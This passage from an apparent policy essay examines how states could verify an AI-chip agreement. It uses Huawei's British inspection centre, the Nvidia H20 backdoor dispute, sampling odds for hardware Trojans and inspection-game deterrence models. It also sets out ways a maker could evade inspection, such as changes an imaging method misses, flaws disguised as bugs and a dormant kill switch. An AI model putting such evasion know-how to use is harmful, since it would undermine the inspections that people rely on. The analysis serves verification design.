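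The HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had given assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it offered "only limited assurance", as Computing reported in *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. It used the same phrase in 2019 and in its *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded real progress on particular faults but not on the quality of Huawei's engineering.

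| Report | Products evaluated in the year before | Matching software to source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product, in a version no British operator could use | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | Four pilot products supplied, with checks on three unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds matched, as a special project | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds matched, as planned | Faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

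Huawei's equipment also came in too many versions. In 2019 four British operators were running five versions of the same Huawei base station. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence for Huawei's claim that they came from a global product line, so the centre could not use the work of inspectors abroad. This is an argument for a treaty to fix one version of a trust anchor and its firmware, so that a match in one country counts in another.

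The inspectors found hundreds of flaws, including passwords left at factory settings and mistakes that could let an outsider crash the equipment. The NCSC blamed poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference, but China could exploit accidental flaws as easily as planted ones.

The HCSEC Oversight Board reasonably took the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working, since Britain learned things about Huawei's software that Huawei seems not to have known. But even with Huawei's cooperation, the centre took most of a decade to confirm that it was reading the right code for just a handful of products. The centre also worked mostly on software. When Huawei began replacing American chips in 2019, the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis and warned that it might have to examine fewer products.

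### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei as a 5G supplier, but capped its share of the equipment connecting phones to the network at 35 per cent and barred it from the sensitive core. Six months later the government reversed that decision, although the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had not found a backdoor.

It cited an American rule from May 2020 that barred factories around the world from using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed, unless they had a licence. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to either redesign its products around other firms' chips, which was risky, or make chips without American tools. Developing those tools would normally take decades. The NCSC feared that HCSEC might never be able to trust equipment made with tools developed in a hurry, so doubts about the tools became a reason to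 stop buying the equipment.

The sanctions also stopped Huawei from sending the affected equipment or designs to the inspectors at HCSEC, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was on the American blacklist. Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company.

In July 2020, UK ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove the rest by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced binding directions to 35 operators. The directions kept the 2027 deadline but allowed more time to remove Huawei from the network core, because a few operators had warned that the original date for the core could cause outages.

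Politics also played a part. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the reversal owed more to the sanctions' effect on supply than to a new view of the technical risk. It also notes that China's standing in Britain had fallen badly. The Trump administration had been pressing its allies to drop Huawei.

The British trial ended because a third government changed what the inspectors would have to inspect, not because inspection had failed to catch China cheating. The inspectors doubted that they could start again with new chips and unfamiliar tools. A treaty that relied on inspecting chips would face the same risk, especially since AI chips change every year or two.

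### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for Chinese customers, keeping its performance within American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July, just as sales were due to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and provide supporting material.

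Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator described tracking and remote shutdown technologies built into Nvidia's H20 chip as a backdoor. Its public case was that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act, and that American AI experts had reportedly said the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither a proposed law nor a mature technology is evidence of what Nvidia put in the H20. The regulator published no test results, firmware analysis or pictures of a circuit.

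Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). No public evidence beyond the company's word supports that statement either. *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips in Response to Chinese* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that experts described the summons as an early supervisory step rather than a formal investigation, though Nvidia had been under a separate Chinese antitrust investigation since December 2024.

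Chinese officials then summoned ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and other technology companies and asked them to explain why they needed the H20. Durdu writes that media close to the regulator advised keeping the chip out of government and other sensitive uses. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported new guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete would have to remove any foreign ones.

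Private companies seem to have had more freedom. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved a first batch for several big internet firms. Nvidia's business in China still did not recover.

Chinese buyers still want the chips that Nvidia is barred from selling them. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, in the network of state-owned China Telecom. The Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* adds that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. They would fill about four standard servers, and a China Telecom customer may have been using them, so the discovery is weak evidence of official policy. Smuggling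 on a larger scale is better evidence of demand. In 2025 Chinese companies reportedly brought in $1 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips in three months, though Nvidia calls the smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

### Using a chip and believing it

Chinese suspicion of American chips may be sincere even though Chinese companies break American law to get them. These companies want computing power, which a chip can supply even if its attestations about itself are false. The buyers do not need those attestations, and smugglers have every reason to avoid Nvidia's online services.

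An inspector, by contrast, needs the attestations to be true. A Chinese official could therefore, without contradiction, let ByteDance train models on H200s and refuse to accept an H200's attestation about what an American laboratory was training.

Bans are poor evidence of what a state would refuse in a treaty, because the stakes are different. A ministry that refuses Nvidia's H20 chips can buy a Chinese chip instead and lose only a little speed. In a treaty, refusing every American trust anchor might mean giving up any check on American AI, which is a much greater loss. A government could also ban a chip from its own offices and still accept the chip's attestations as one source of evidence among several.

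Both encryption cases involved spying on users, so neither tests that kind of reliance. The nearest precedent for false reports is probably Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and that journalists have traced to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while the centrifuges spun at dangerous speeds. Siemens made the industrial controllers, but no public evidence shows that it knowingly helped the attackers. So states have falsified an instrument's readings to deceive a rival, but no public case shows a state using the instrument's maker to do it.

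### Buying at home

Governments that distrust foreign chips can try to buy domestic ones. The Pentagon started its Trusted Foundry Program in the early 2000s, as advanced chipmaking was moving to Asia. It contracted with IBM to make sensitive chips in American factories, and later accredited other firms for design, packaging and testing. The arrangement depended on those firms staying competitive and American. In 2015 IBM sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, and three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips, leaving the Pentagon with no trusted factory for them.

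Since about 2020 the US Defense Department has been moving towards what officials call quantifiable assurance. Engineers assume that any supplier might be compromised and gather evidence about each chip from its design files, production records and tests, instead of trusting a factory because the government has accredited it. The NSA's new levels of assurance for custom chips follow the same logic. This approach is much closer than accreditation to what a state would have to do if it relied on a rival's chip.

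The US government still supports domestic chip factories. In 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make chips for the military, and in August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The stake may help secure American supplies, but it will not reassure the Chinese government about Intel's processors, which provide one of the two attestations in some Nvidia systems.

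China controls purchases more directly. Rules issued in December 2023 told government bodies to favour processors and operating systems from an approved list. The *Financial Times* found that the first list had 18 processors, including chips from Huawei and the state-backed firm Phytium, and none from Intel or AMD. China has separately ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The CAC can also bar a particular supplier. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker, after a security review whose technical findings it did not publish.

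China may not control every step in producing its firms' chips. Some Chinese processors use designs or instruction sets that originated with American or British firms. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan through front companies. If the allegations are true, China's leading alternative to Nvidia has relied on a foreign manufacturer that had reason to cut it off.

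So both governments accept some risk in the chips they buy from domestic firms. They are stricter with a rival's products, but Beijing's rules have mostly restricted where those chips may be used, with the tightest limits on the state's own systems.

### What the record is worth

Most of the known cases came out through leaks, and others may still be secret. Journalists learned the full story of Crypto AG from intelligence files, and Snowden's documents supplied the main evidence that the NSA had planted the weakness in Dual_EC. Only the change at Juniper was found through a code review. If a secret arrangement had a 2 per cent chance of exposure each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 67 per cent chance of still being secret after 20 years (0.98²⁰). At that rate, about two 20-year-old operations would remain hidden for every one the public knew about.

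The known cases are mostly American, but that may only be because more American secrets leak. Nobody has published a Chinese counterpart to the CIA's history of Crypto AG, but its absence gives Washington little reason to think Beijing has been more restrained, particularly since Chinese intelligence law is so broad.

Refusals need to be interpreted as cautiously as silence, because a government that wants to protect its own chipmakers has a reason to call foreign chips dangerous. CSIS notes that Beijing has used American export controls to justify heavy investment in domestic firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. The attacks on the H20 openly mixed security and protectionist motives. According to Durdu, the outlets that called it unsafe also called it technologically inferior and bad for the environment, complaints unrelated to backdoors.

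The two motives would lead to different policies. A government that feared backdoors would keep foreign chips out of ministries and military sites first, whether or not it had good replacements. A government that wanted to help its own industry would ban the chips its firms could replace and admit the ones they couldn't. China has done some of both. The limits on state-funded data centres fit the first pattern fairly well, though they also guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. The reported approval of H200s soon after officials had discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 fits the second, since a backdoor in an H200 would be at least as dangerous as one in an H20.

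States that are not rivals of a supplier's government can fear it too. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control through its software. They also worry about cost, so their motives are mixed, as China's are. If Beijing objects to American chips partly for industrial reasons, better inspection alone would not remove the objection, and a trust anchor that gave Chinese firms a share of the work might have a better chance of satisfying Beijing.

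## The odds of catching a planted fault, and whether they deter

Imaging a chip in detail destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample of what a factory makes. Sampling may still deter a maker state from cheating if the sample is likely to include an altered chip and the state would lose more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. The odds of sampling an altered chip take only simple arithmetic to work out, and although the losses and gains are mostly guesswork, rough figures are enough to show which kinds of cheating a given level of inspection could deter.

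### How many altered chips a sample catches

Suppose a maker hides n altered chips in a large production run, and inspectors pick each chip for destruction with probability p. Any one altered chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one finished device in 1,000. If the maker has altered 1,000 chips, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If it has altered only 10, the chance is about 1 per cent. Their footnote gives the 63 per cent figure correctly but mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none of the altered chips.

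| Altered chips | Chance of sampling at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | Share of all chips to destroy for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

If ten chips in a run of 100,000 had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy and image about 26,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

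So sampling works against cheating that needs many chips, such as getting around limits on AI development, but not against stealing a model through a single device. Aarne and Petrie add that a few compromised devices would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deploying a model. A sample of one in 1,000 would help an inspector who fears a hidden training run much more than a host who fears a leak, and it would not help against forged certificates.

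### When inspectors look and miss

An altered chip gives the maker away only if inspectors both pick it and recognise what they see. If each look succeeds with probability d, the chance of catching the maker is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 1,000 chips have been altered, one chip in 1,000 is sampled, and each inspection of an altered chip has a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, the chance of catching at least one is 39 per cent. Doubling the sampling rate would raise that to 63 per cent.

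That works only if the misses are independent, as they would be if dust had covered the altered spot on one chip but not on the next. Some misses repeat on every chip. If the maker swaps two cells that look identical from behind, as some did on the 28 nm chip, a microscope behind the chip will miss the swap every time. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the method can't see this kind of change at all, and that otherwise it always can. With 1,000 altered chips, the two assumptions lead to very different results:

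| Sampling rate | Each look has a 50% chance of success | 50% chance that the method is blind to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

More sampling can't raise the odds in the last column above 50 per cent. The true odds could be far lower, because a maker who knew the inspectors' method would pick a change that the method was likely to miss. Beyond a certain point, inspectors would do better to spend their money on a second method than on more chips.

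### A backdoor in every chip

The maker could instead put the backdoor in every chip. Even a sample of one would then contain it, but inspectors might not recognise it. If the designer had put it in the layout, comparing the chips with the layout or with each other would show no difference.

A dishonest foundry can cause a similar problem. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images*, point out that a buyer who distrusts the foundry has no clean chip for comparison. They add that a foundry may alter only part of a batch if the gain justifies the expense of a second set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit. Cutting up a few chips would then not show that the rest were clean.

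If only some chips in a batch have been altered, they differ from the rest, and Ashok and colleagues use this difference to detect Trojans. They lay a small diamond on a running chip and photograph the diamond's glow, which reveals the magnetic fields from the chip's currents. Imaging an area of about four by four millimetres takes one to five minutes. Software then sorts the images into groups without labels showing which chips are clean. The method detected Trojans whose triggers made up as little as 0.5 per cent of the circuit.

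The method leaves the silicon intact, so inspectors could in principle use it on every chip instead of a sample. But the team tested it on reprogrammable chips with their packaging opened. Also, 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors would be 400 million, and a Trojan may need only a handful of gates. The method would suit a small trust anchor better. It also couldn't find a backdoor that every chip shared, because all the chips would fall into one group.

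The same distinction affects the options for faster scanning. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding different chips down to different layers and using many electron beams. They also suggest scanning the same layer on several chips at once, since inspectors need more than one image to remove noise, and perhaps slicing a chip from top to bottom and scanning the slices. They note that some mask-drawing machines already have 260,000 beams each. If a microscope with 100 beams worked 100 times as fast as an ordinary one, photographing the lowest layer of an H100 would take about 13 days instead of three and a half years.

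Using a different chip for each layer works well if every chip has the backdoor, but badly if only a few do, because inspectors must then happen to scan an altered layer on an altered chip. If a Trojan touches five of a chip's 100 layers, scanning one layer of an altered chip has at most a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. With 1,000 altered chips and a sample of one in 1,000, the overall chance of detection therefore falls from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. Adding more beams speeds up the work without this drawback.

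### Guarding the production line

Aarne and Petrie would not leave everything to the final sample. They propose safeguards all the way from the factory to the customer:

1. Cameras and observers watch production continuously, with perhaps one observer from each major bloc on site. Factory staff undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.
2. Someone other than the manufacturer tests every processor. Chips from each production line go to randomly chosen testing sites, so the maker can't steer them to a friendly one.
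3. The devices travel in packaging that shows any tampering.
4. Inspectors take the random sample, feed the devices unexpected inputs, check that they disable themselves when someone tampers with them, and image some of them in detail.
5. Each customer receives a random selection of devices.
6. Independent researchers can obtain random devices to attack, and authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, earn rewards for getting a compromised device through the process.

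Aarne and Petrie think that beating all these layers would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. But they also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten of those, they would image only one in 10,000 chips overall, and their chance of photographing at least one of 1,000 altered chips would be about 10 per cent instead of 63. A dormant Trojan in a sampled chip that was not imaged could pass the cheaper tests.

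Random delivery makes tampering easier to catch because the maker has to alter more chips to reach its target. Suppose a maker wants ten altered chips in one laboratory, which buys 5 per cent of the output. If the maker chooses who gets which chip, it needs to alter only ten, and a sample of one in 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including one of them. If delivery is random, it has to alter about 200 for ten to arrive, and the chance rises to 18 per cent. With a sample of one in 100, the chance would be 87 per cent. Random delivery would have hindered Crypto AG, which sold secure machines to some governments and rigged ones to others.

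All of this depends on neither side being able to rig the selection of chips for inspection. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, suggests listing every chip in a public register and using a public source of random numbers to choose the sample. It also suggests mixing in some deliberately altered chips and revealing which they were only after the inspectors had reported. These decoys are meant to catch lazy inspectors, but they would also provide an estimate of d. If inspectors found 45 of 50 decoys, they would probably find about 90 per cent of real alterations of the same kind.

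The notes leave two problems open. The manufacturer would have to make the decoys, which would give it a new chance to cheat. And an inspector who has destroyed a chip can't easily prove what was in it. Stopping halfway and keeping the remains might help, but a half-destroyed chip can no longer use its keys to prove which chip it was. The workshop's other idea was to do the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts.

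### When cheating pays

The mathematics of deterring a cheat with limited inspections began with arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could check only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line. Dresher assumed the other side might tamper with the items to make a violation harder to find. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey the field that grew out of such work.

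Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version for treaties. A state that complies gets nothing extra. A state that cheats gains G if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L.

This is positive, so cheating pays, whenever

q < G ÷ (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the cheat. Here are three cases with invented values, assuming that inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and recognise every altered chip they pick:

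| Case | Altered chips | Gain | Loss | Detection needed | Actual detection | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a useful training run | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 63% | −26 |
| Spying on one laboratory | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1% | +9 |
| Hiding a run that could win a decisive lead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 63% | +305 |

Without more sampling, inspection deters only the ordinary training run. At the same sampling rate, it would deter the spying only if the loss from being caught were about 100 times the gain. Sampling 2.4 chips in 1,000 would be enough to deter the run for a decisive lead, because it would raise the chance of detection to the required 91 per cent.

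The maker can also choose how many chips to alter. Suppose each one adds the same amount g to the gain. At a sampling rate p, the most profitable number is then roughly

n = 1/p − L/g.

If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and the maker's loss from being caught equals the value of 500 altered chips, the maker does best by altering 500. If the loss equals the value of 1,000 or more, altering any chips leaves the maker worse off. Doubling the sampling rate halves the loss needed to deter cheating.

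False alarms make honesty less attractive. If an honest maker has a 20 per cent chance of a false accusation with a payoff of −50, the expected payoff from honesty falls from zero to −10, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the ordinary training run rises from 50 to 55 per cent. False alarms also weaken the incentive to inspect. While everyone complies, inspections produce only false alarms, so inspectors have a reason to skip them, and a maker who expects this has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for inspectors to commit publicly to inspecting every time and to announce how strict they will be, which makes compliance the maker's best response.

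Inspectors also have to avoid running out of inspections. In Dresher's model, the cheat can count the inspector's visits. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel extends the model to a cheat who may break the rules more than once, for rewards that may differ, and finds that the inspector's best plan stays the same. In the simplest case, a factory makes two batches, inspectors can watch only one, and the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught. The inspectors' best plan is to watch the first batch with a probability of one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. If they use it on the first, the factory can cheat on the second without risk. The on-site observers that Aarne and Petrie want would close this gap. Inspectors have more leeway with finished chips than with factory visits, because they can still sample a 2027 batch in 2029.

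### A model of an AI agreement

Aarne and Petrie have a model of their own for whether two powers would keep to an AI agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing an AI race at 0, the same as a catastrophe that harms both sides. Three other numbers matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race. They assume it is at most 1.5.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe. They assume it is at least 0.1.
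- P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Quick detection keeps it near 0.5.

The agreement is stable if cheating is worth less than cooperating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

With their figures, 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74, so a state would need about a 3 in 4 chance of winning before cheating made sense. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection could make a state very unlikely to be that confident.

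The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that value is 2 instead of 1.5, a 56 per cent chance of victory is enough. Their figure for the probability of catastrophe is also rough. They base it partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent, and they set it higher because a race without an agreement would be more dangerous. They say the agreement is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but this appears to be a misprint, since their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33 per cent, not 67.

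Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cooperation look safer than it is. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, a 68 per cent chance of winning would be enough to justify cheating.

The only punishment for cheating in this model is the race that follows discovery. A backdoor in the trust anchor would therefore be especially damaging, because it would delay discovery while the cheat's lead grew. Aarne and Petrie worry most about agreements in which the chips themselves enforce the rules, because a software or firmware flaw could lift the restrictions on one side's chips all at once while the other side's remained restricted.

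### Flaws that look like mistakes

A maker can weaken the link between detection and punishment by planting a fault that looks like an honest mistake. *Features, Bugs, and Backdoors*, a statement from the American network equipment maker Cisco, separates the three by intent and by whether customers know about them. Inspectors who find an undocumented circuit can't see why it is there. *Security, Reliability and Backdoors* (2014), a set of Cambridge University slides, adds that many chip manufacturers include undocumented features for factory testing and debugging, which an outsider can't distinguish from backdoors.

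One such dispute concerned a chip from Microsemi, a Californian firm. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported that they could reprogram its supposedly secure memory, and called this the first real-world detection of a backdoor in a microchip. According to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*, Microsemi said it had "not been able to confirm or deny" the finding. Sanctions would be hard to justify on that basis.

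Suppose that only a fraction c of discoveries lead to punishment, and that in the other cases the maker apologises, fixes the flaw and loses only the backdoor. Cheating then pays whenever

q < G ÷ (G + c × L).

If the gain from planting a fault equals the loss from being punished for it, deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of detection when every discovery is punished, and 83 per cent when only one in five is.

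However, disguising a backdoor can make it easier to find. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in software, discusses "bugdoors", which are backdoors disguised as ordinary bugs. They are easier to deny, but engineers can find them with ordinary bug-hunting tools such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. A bugdoor therefore tends to lower c but raise q.

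A treaty could also treat any undocumented function in a trust anchor as a violation, regardless of intent. Cisco already holds that a company should document everything it designs into a product, including diagnostic tools. But this rule would sometimes penalize honest makers for real mistakes. British inspectors, for example, found hundreds of flaws in Huawei's equipment and blamed poor engineering. A strict rule would therefore suit a small, carefully reviewed trust anchor much better than a whole AI chip.

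### A backdoor saved for a crisis

A maker might plant a backdoor and leave it unused for years. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use a secret way into a rival's computers. It defines stealth as the chance that the way in still works next year if the state uses it now, and persistence as the chance that it still works if the state waits. Waiting makes sense when stealth is low, persistence is high and the largest gains are rare.

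A hidden kill switch fits that description well. Using it would reveal it, so its stealth is close to zero. Nobody can patch a circuit, so the switch's persistence is high until somebody finds it or the owner replaces the chip. To illustrate their formula, suppose a die roll sets each year's prize at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Suppose also that the switch works only once and never decays, and that each year's delay reduces the value of a prize by 10 per cent. Using the switch at once is worth 10.5 on average, while waiting for a prize of 32 is worth 21.3.

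In a war, a maker state might no longer care about the penalties, because it would already have lost the treaty and the trade. L would then be close to zero, and even a high chance of detection would hardly deter the state from using the switch. Deterrence has to work earlier, when the state decides whether to plant the switch and leave it in place. The delay between planting and use helps inspectors. If they sampled one chip in 1,000 every year for five years, their chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips would be over 99 per cent. With only ten altered chips, which would not shut down much, the chance would be 5 per cent.

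### Late discovery, and finders who keep quiet

A state can gain intelligence from a planted fault immediately but is punished only once the fault is discovered. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days before discovery for attacks that use a previously unknown software flaw. Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months, and Crypto AG's owners had decades before they were exposed. If leaders value a loss 10 per cent less for each year it lies in the future, a loss of 100 in 20 years' time counts as only 12 today. With a gain of 100, the chance of detection needed to deter the operation would rise from 50 per cent to 89 per cent. The leaders who ordered it might also have left office before any punishment came.

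More frequent inspections reduce the gain from cheating as well as the delay in detecting it. In another of Avenhaus's models, the gain grows steadily until discovery, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds the violation. With only that inspection, and leaving false alarms aside, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. One well-timed extra inspection lowers this threshold to half a year's gain if it never misses a violation, or two thirds of a year's gain if it misses half the time.

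A government that finds a backdoor may also decide to keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, studied declassified American documents on the spread of nuclear weapons. They found that American leaders hid other countries' violations when they thought a weapons programme was irreversible and that publicity would lead more countries to break the rules, but shared what they knew when they thought they could still reverse it. A backdoor in chips already installed all over the world might also look irreversible, and exposing it could lead other states to abandon the agreement or plant backdoors of their own.

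States may also stay silent to protect their methods. Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue in *Nuclear Proliferation* that states often want to reveal violations but fear exposing how they learned of them. An international body that can handle secret intelligence may ease that fear. The problem would be smaller if joint inspectors found the backdoor under a microscope than if a spy had stolen the plans.

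The finder might also want to use the backdoor. Whoever changed the constant in Juniper's firewalls took over a weakness that was already there and told nobody. A relying state could feed false information through a backdoor it had found, which would turn the maker's gain into a loss. A maker state therefore risks harm even if its rival stays silent, but this risk is a much less predictable deterrent than an announced penalty.

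### What the vendor could lose

Lost foreign sales would be a penalty that no government had to organise. The Clipper chip is an encouraging precedent. According to the trade magazine CIO, it failed because almost nobody wanted a system whose security depended on the honesty of the American government. But customers knew about the chip's backdoor from the start, so the case is weak evidence of how they would react to a hidden one.

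Juniper is a closer comparison, and its revenue still rose from about $4.9 billion in 2015, when it announced the change to its firewalls, to about $5.0 billion in 2016. But customers could see Juniper as the victim of a break-in. They would probably be less forgiving of a vendor that had planted a backdoor itself, especially if they had a good alternative.

A large loss deters only in proportion to the chance of discovery. Suppose a scandal would cost a chipmaker $60 billion in foreign sales. With 1,000 altered chips, the 63 per cent chance of discovery makes the expected loss about $38 billion. With ten, the chance is 1 per cent and the expected loss is $600 million, which a government might consider a fair price for another country's best AI model. Selling the same chip worldwide would raise the odds of discovery, because every customer's engineers could look for the flaw and any of them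 could make it public.

Vendors could also gain from a trustworthy scheme. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used its chips, it might not need sweeping export bans, and American companies could sell more. A backdoor scandal would put those sales at risk too.

But the firm would bear most of this loss, while its government would get the stolen model or the secret lead. A firm that expected to lose $38 billion would have strong reason to fight an order to cheat. Its government might give the order anyway, particularly if it thought cheating would win it a decisive lead in AI.

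## Adequate rather than perfect verification

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons even though neither could detect every violation. American officials called their standard "adequate verification". This precedent counts against premise 4, the claim that a relying state will accept only a trust anchor that inspection has cleared of backdoors.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

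*The politics of verification*, from a 1985 book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the phrase "adequate verification" to President Nixon's instructions to his negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for an effective response. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that this put Moscow in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and American intelligence would detect anything larger in time to respond.

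The argument got an early test in 1979, when the United States lost its listening posts for Soviet missile tests in the Iranian revolution. A press report in the CIA's archive quotes an estimate that replacing enough of their coverage would take about a year. The United States might miss some test flights in the meantime, but each new Soviet missile needed about 20 over several years. If the remaining sensors had an even chance of observing each flight, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. Aspin (1979), in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, argued that American surveillance could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant advantage by cheating. The British government told Parliament that it had no reason to doubt the American judgment (Hansard (1979)).

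Some critics objected to the word "adequate". One senator asked Brown whether his wife would be satisfied to hear that he had been "adequately" faithful. Other critics thought small violations mattered because they showed whether Moscow would keep its word. The most suspicious were not reassured by the lack of evidence, and had a slogan: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI points out that this is true by definition, and that no inspection could satisfy someone who demands proof that nothing is hidden. The strong version of the case against a rival's trust anchor likewise requires proof that nothing is hidden in a chip.

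The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" as the standard for verification. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, explains that officials also wanted to detect violations with no military importance, because Moscow would gain politically if it could break treaties at will. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) argued that the old standard had failed even on its own terms, because Soviet violations, such as a new long-range missile, the SS-25, were often militarily significant and nobody had deterred them.

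In practice the two standards were much alike. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate in 1988. His definition of effective verification became the standard one. It required that the United States be able to detect any militarily significant violation of the treaty's limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Woolf quotes him as offering "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* contains nearly the same definition and adds that the ability to detect and respond also deters.

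How much confidence a government needs depends partly on politics. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions, because the Bush administration thought neither side had any interest in cheating. By 2020 relations were much worse, and *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) argued for a stricter standard than the one applied to New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. A US government guide quoted by SIPRI lists four considerations: how hostile the parties are, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the victim could respond, and what the treaty is worth politically. For an AI agreement between the United States and China, the first three would all call for strict verification. The fourth could justify less strict verification if both governments badly wanted the agreement.

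### Putting numbers on "significant"

A significant violation can be defined as a share of what a state already has. SIPRI describes a proposal to ban the production of bomb material, under which verification would be adequate if it could probably detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. An extra 1 per cent a year would hardly change the military balance, but it would be enough for at least 1,000 new weapons a year. Brown warned that a president who called this adequate would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

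Percentages work even less well for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One per cent of that is about 200,000 chips, more than the 10,000 or 100,000 that training a frontier model may take (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

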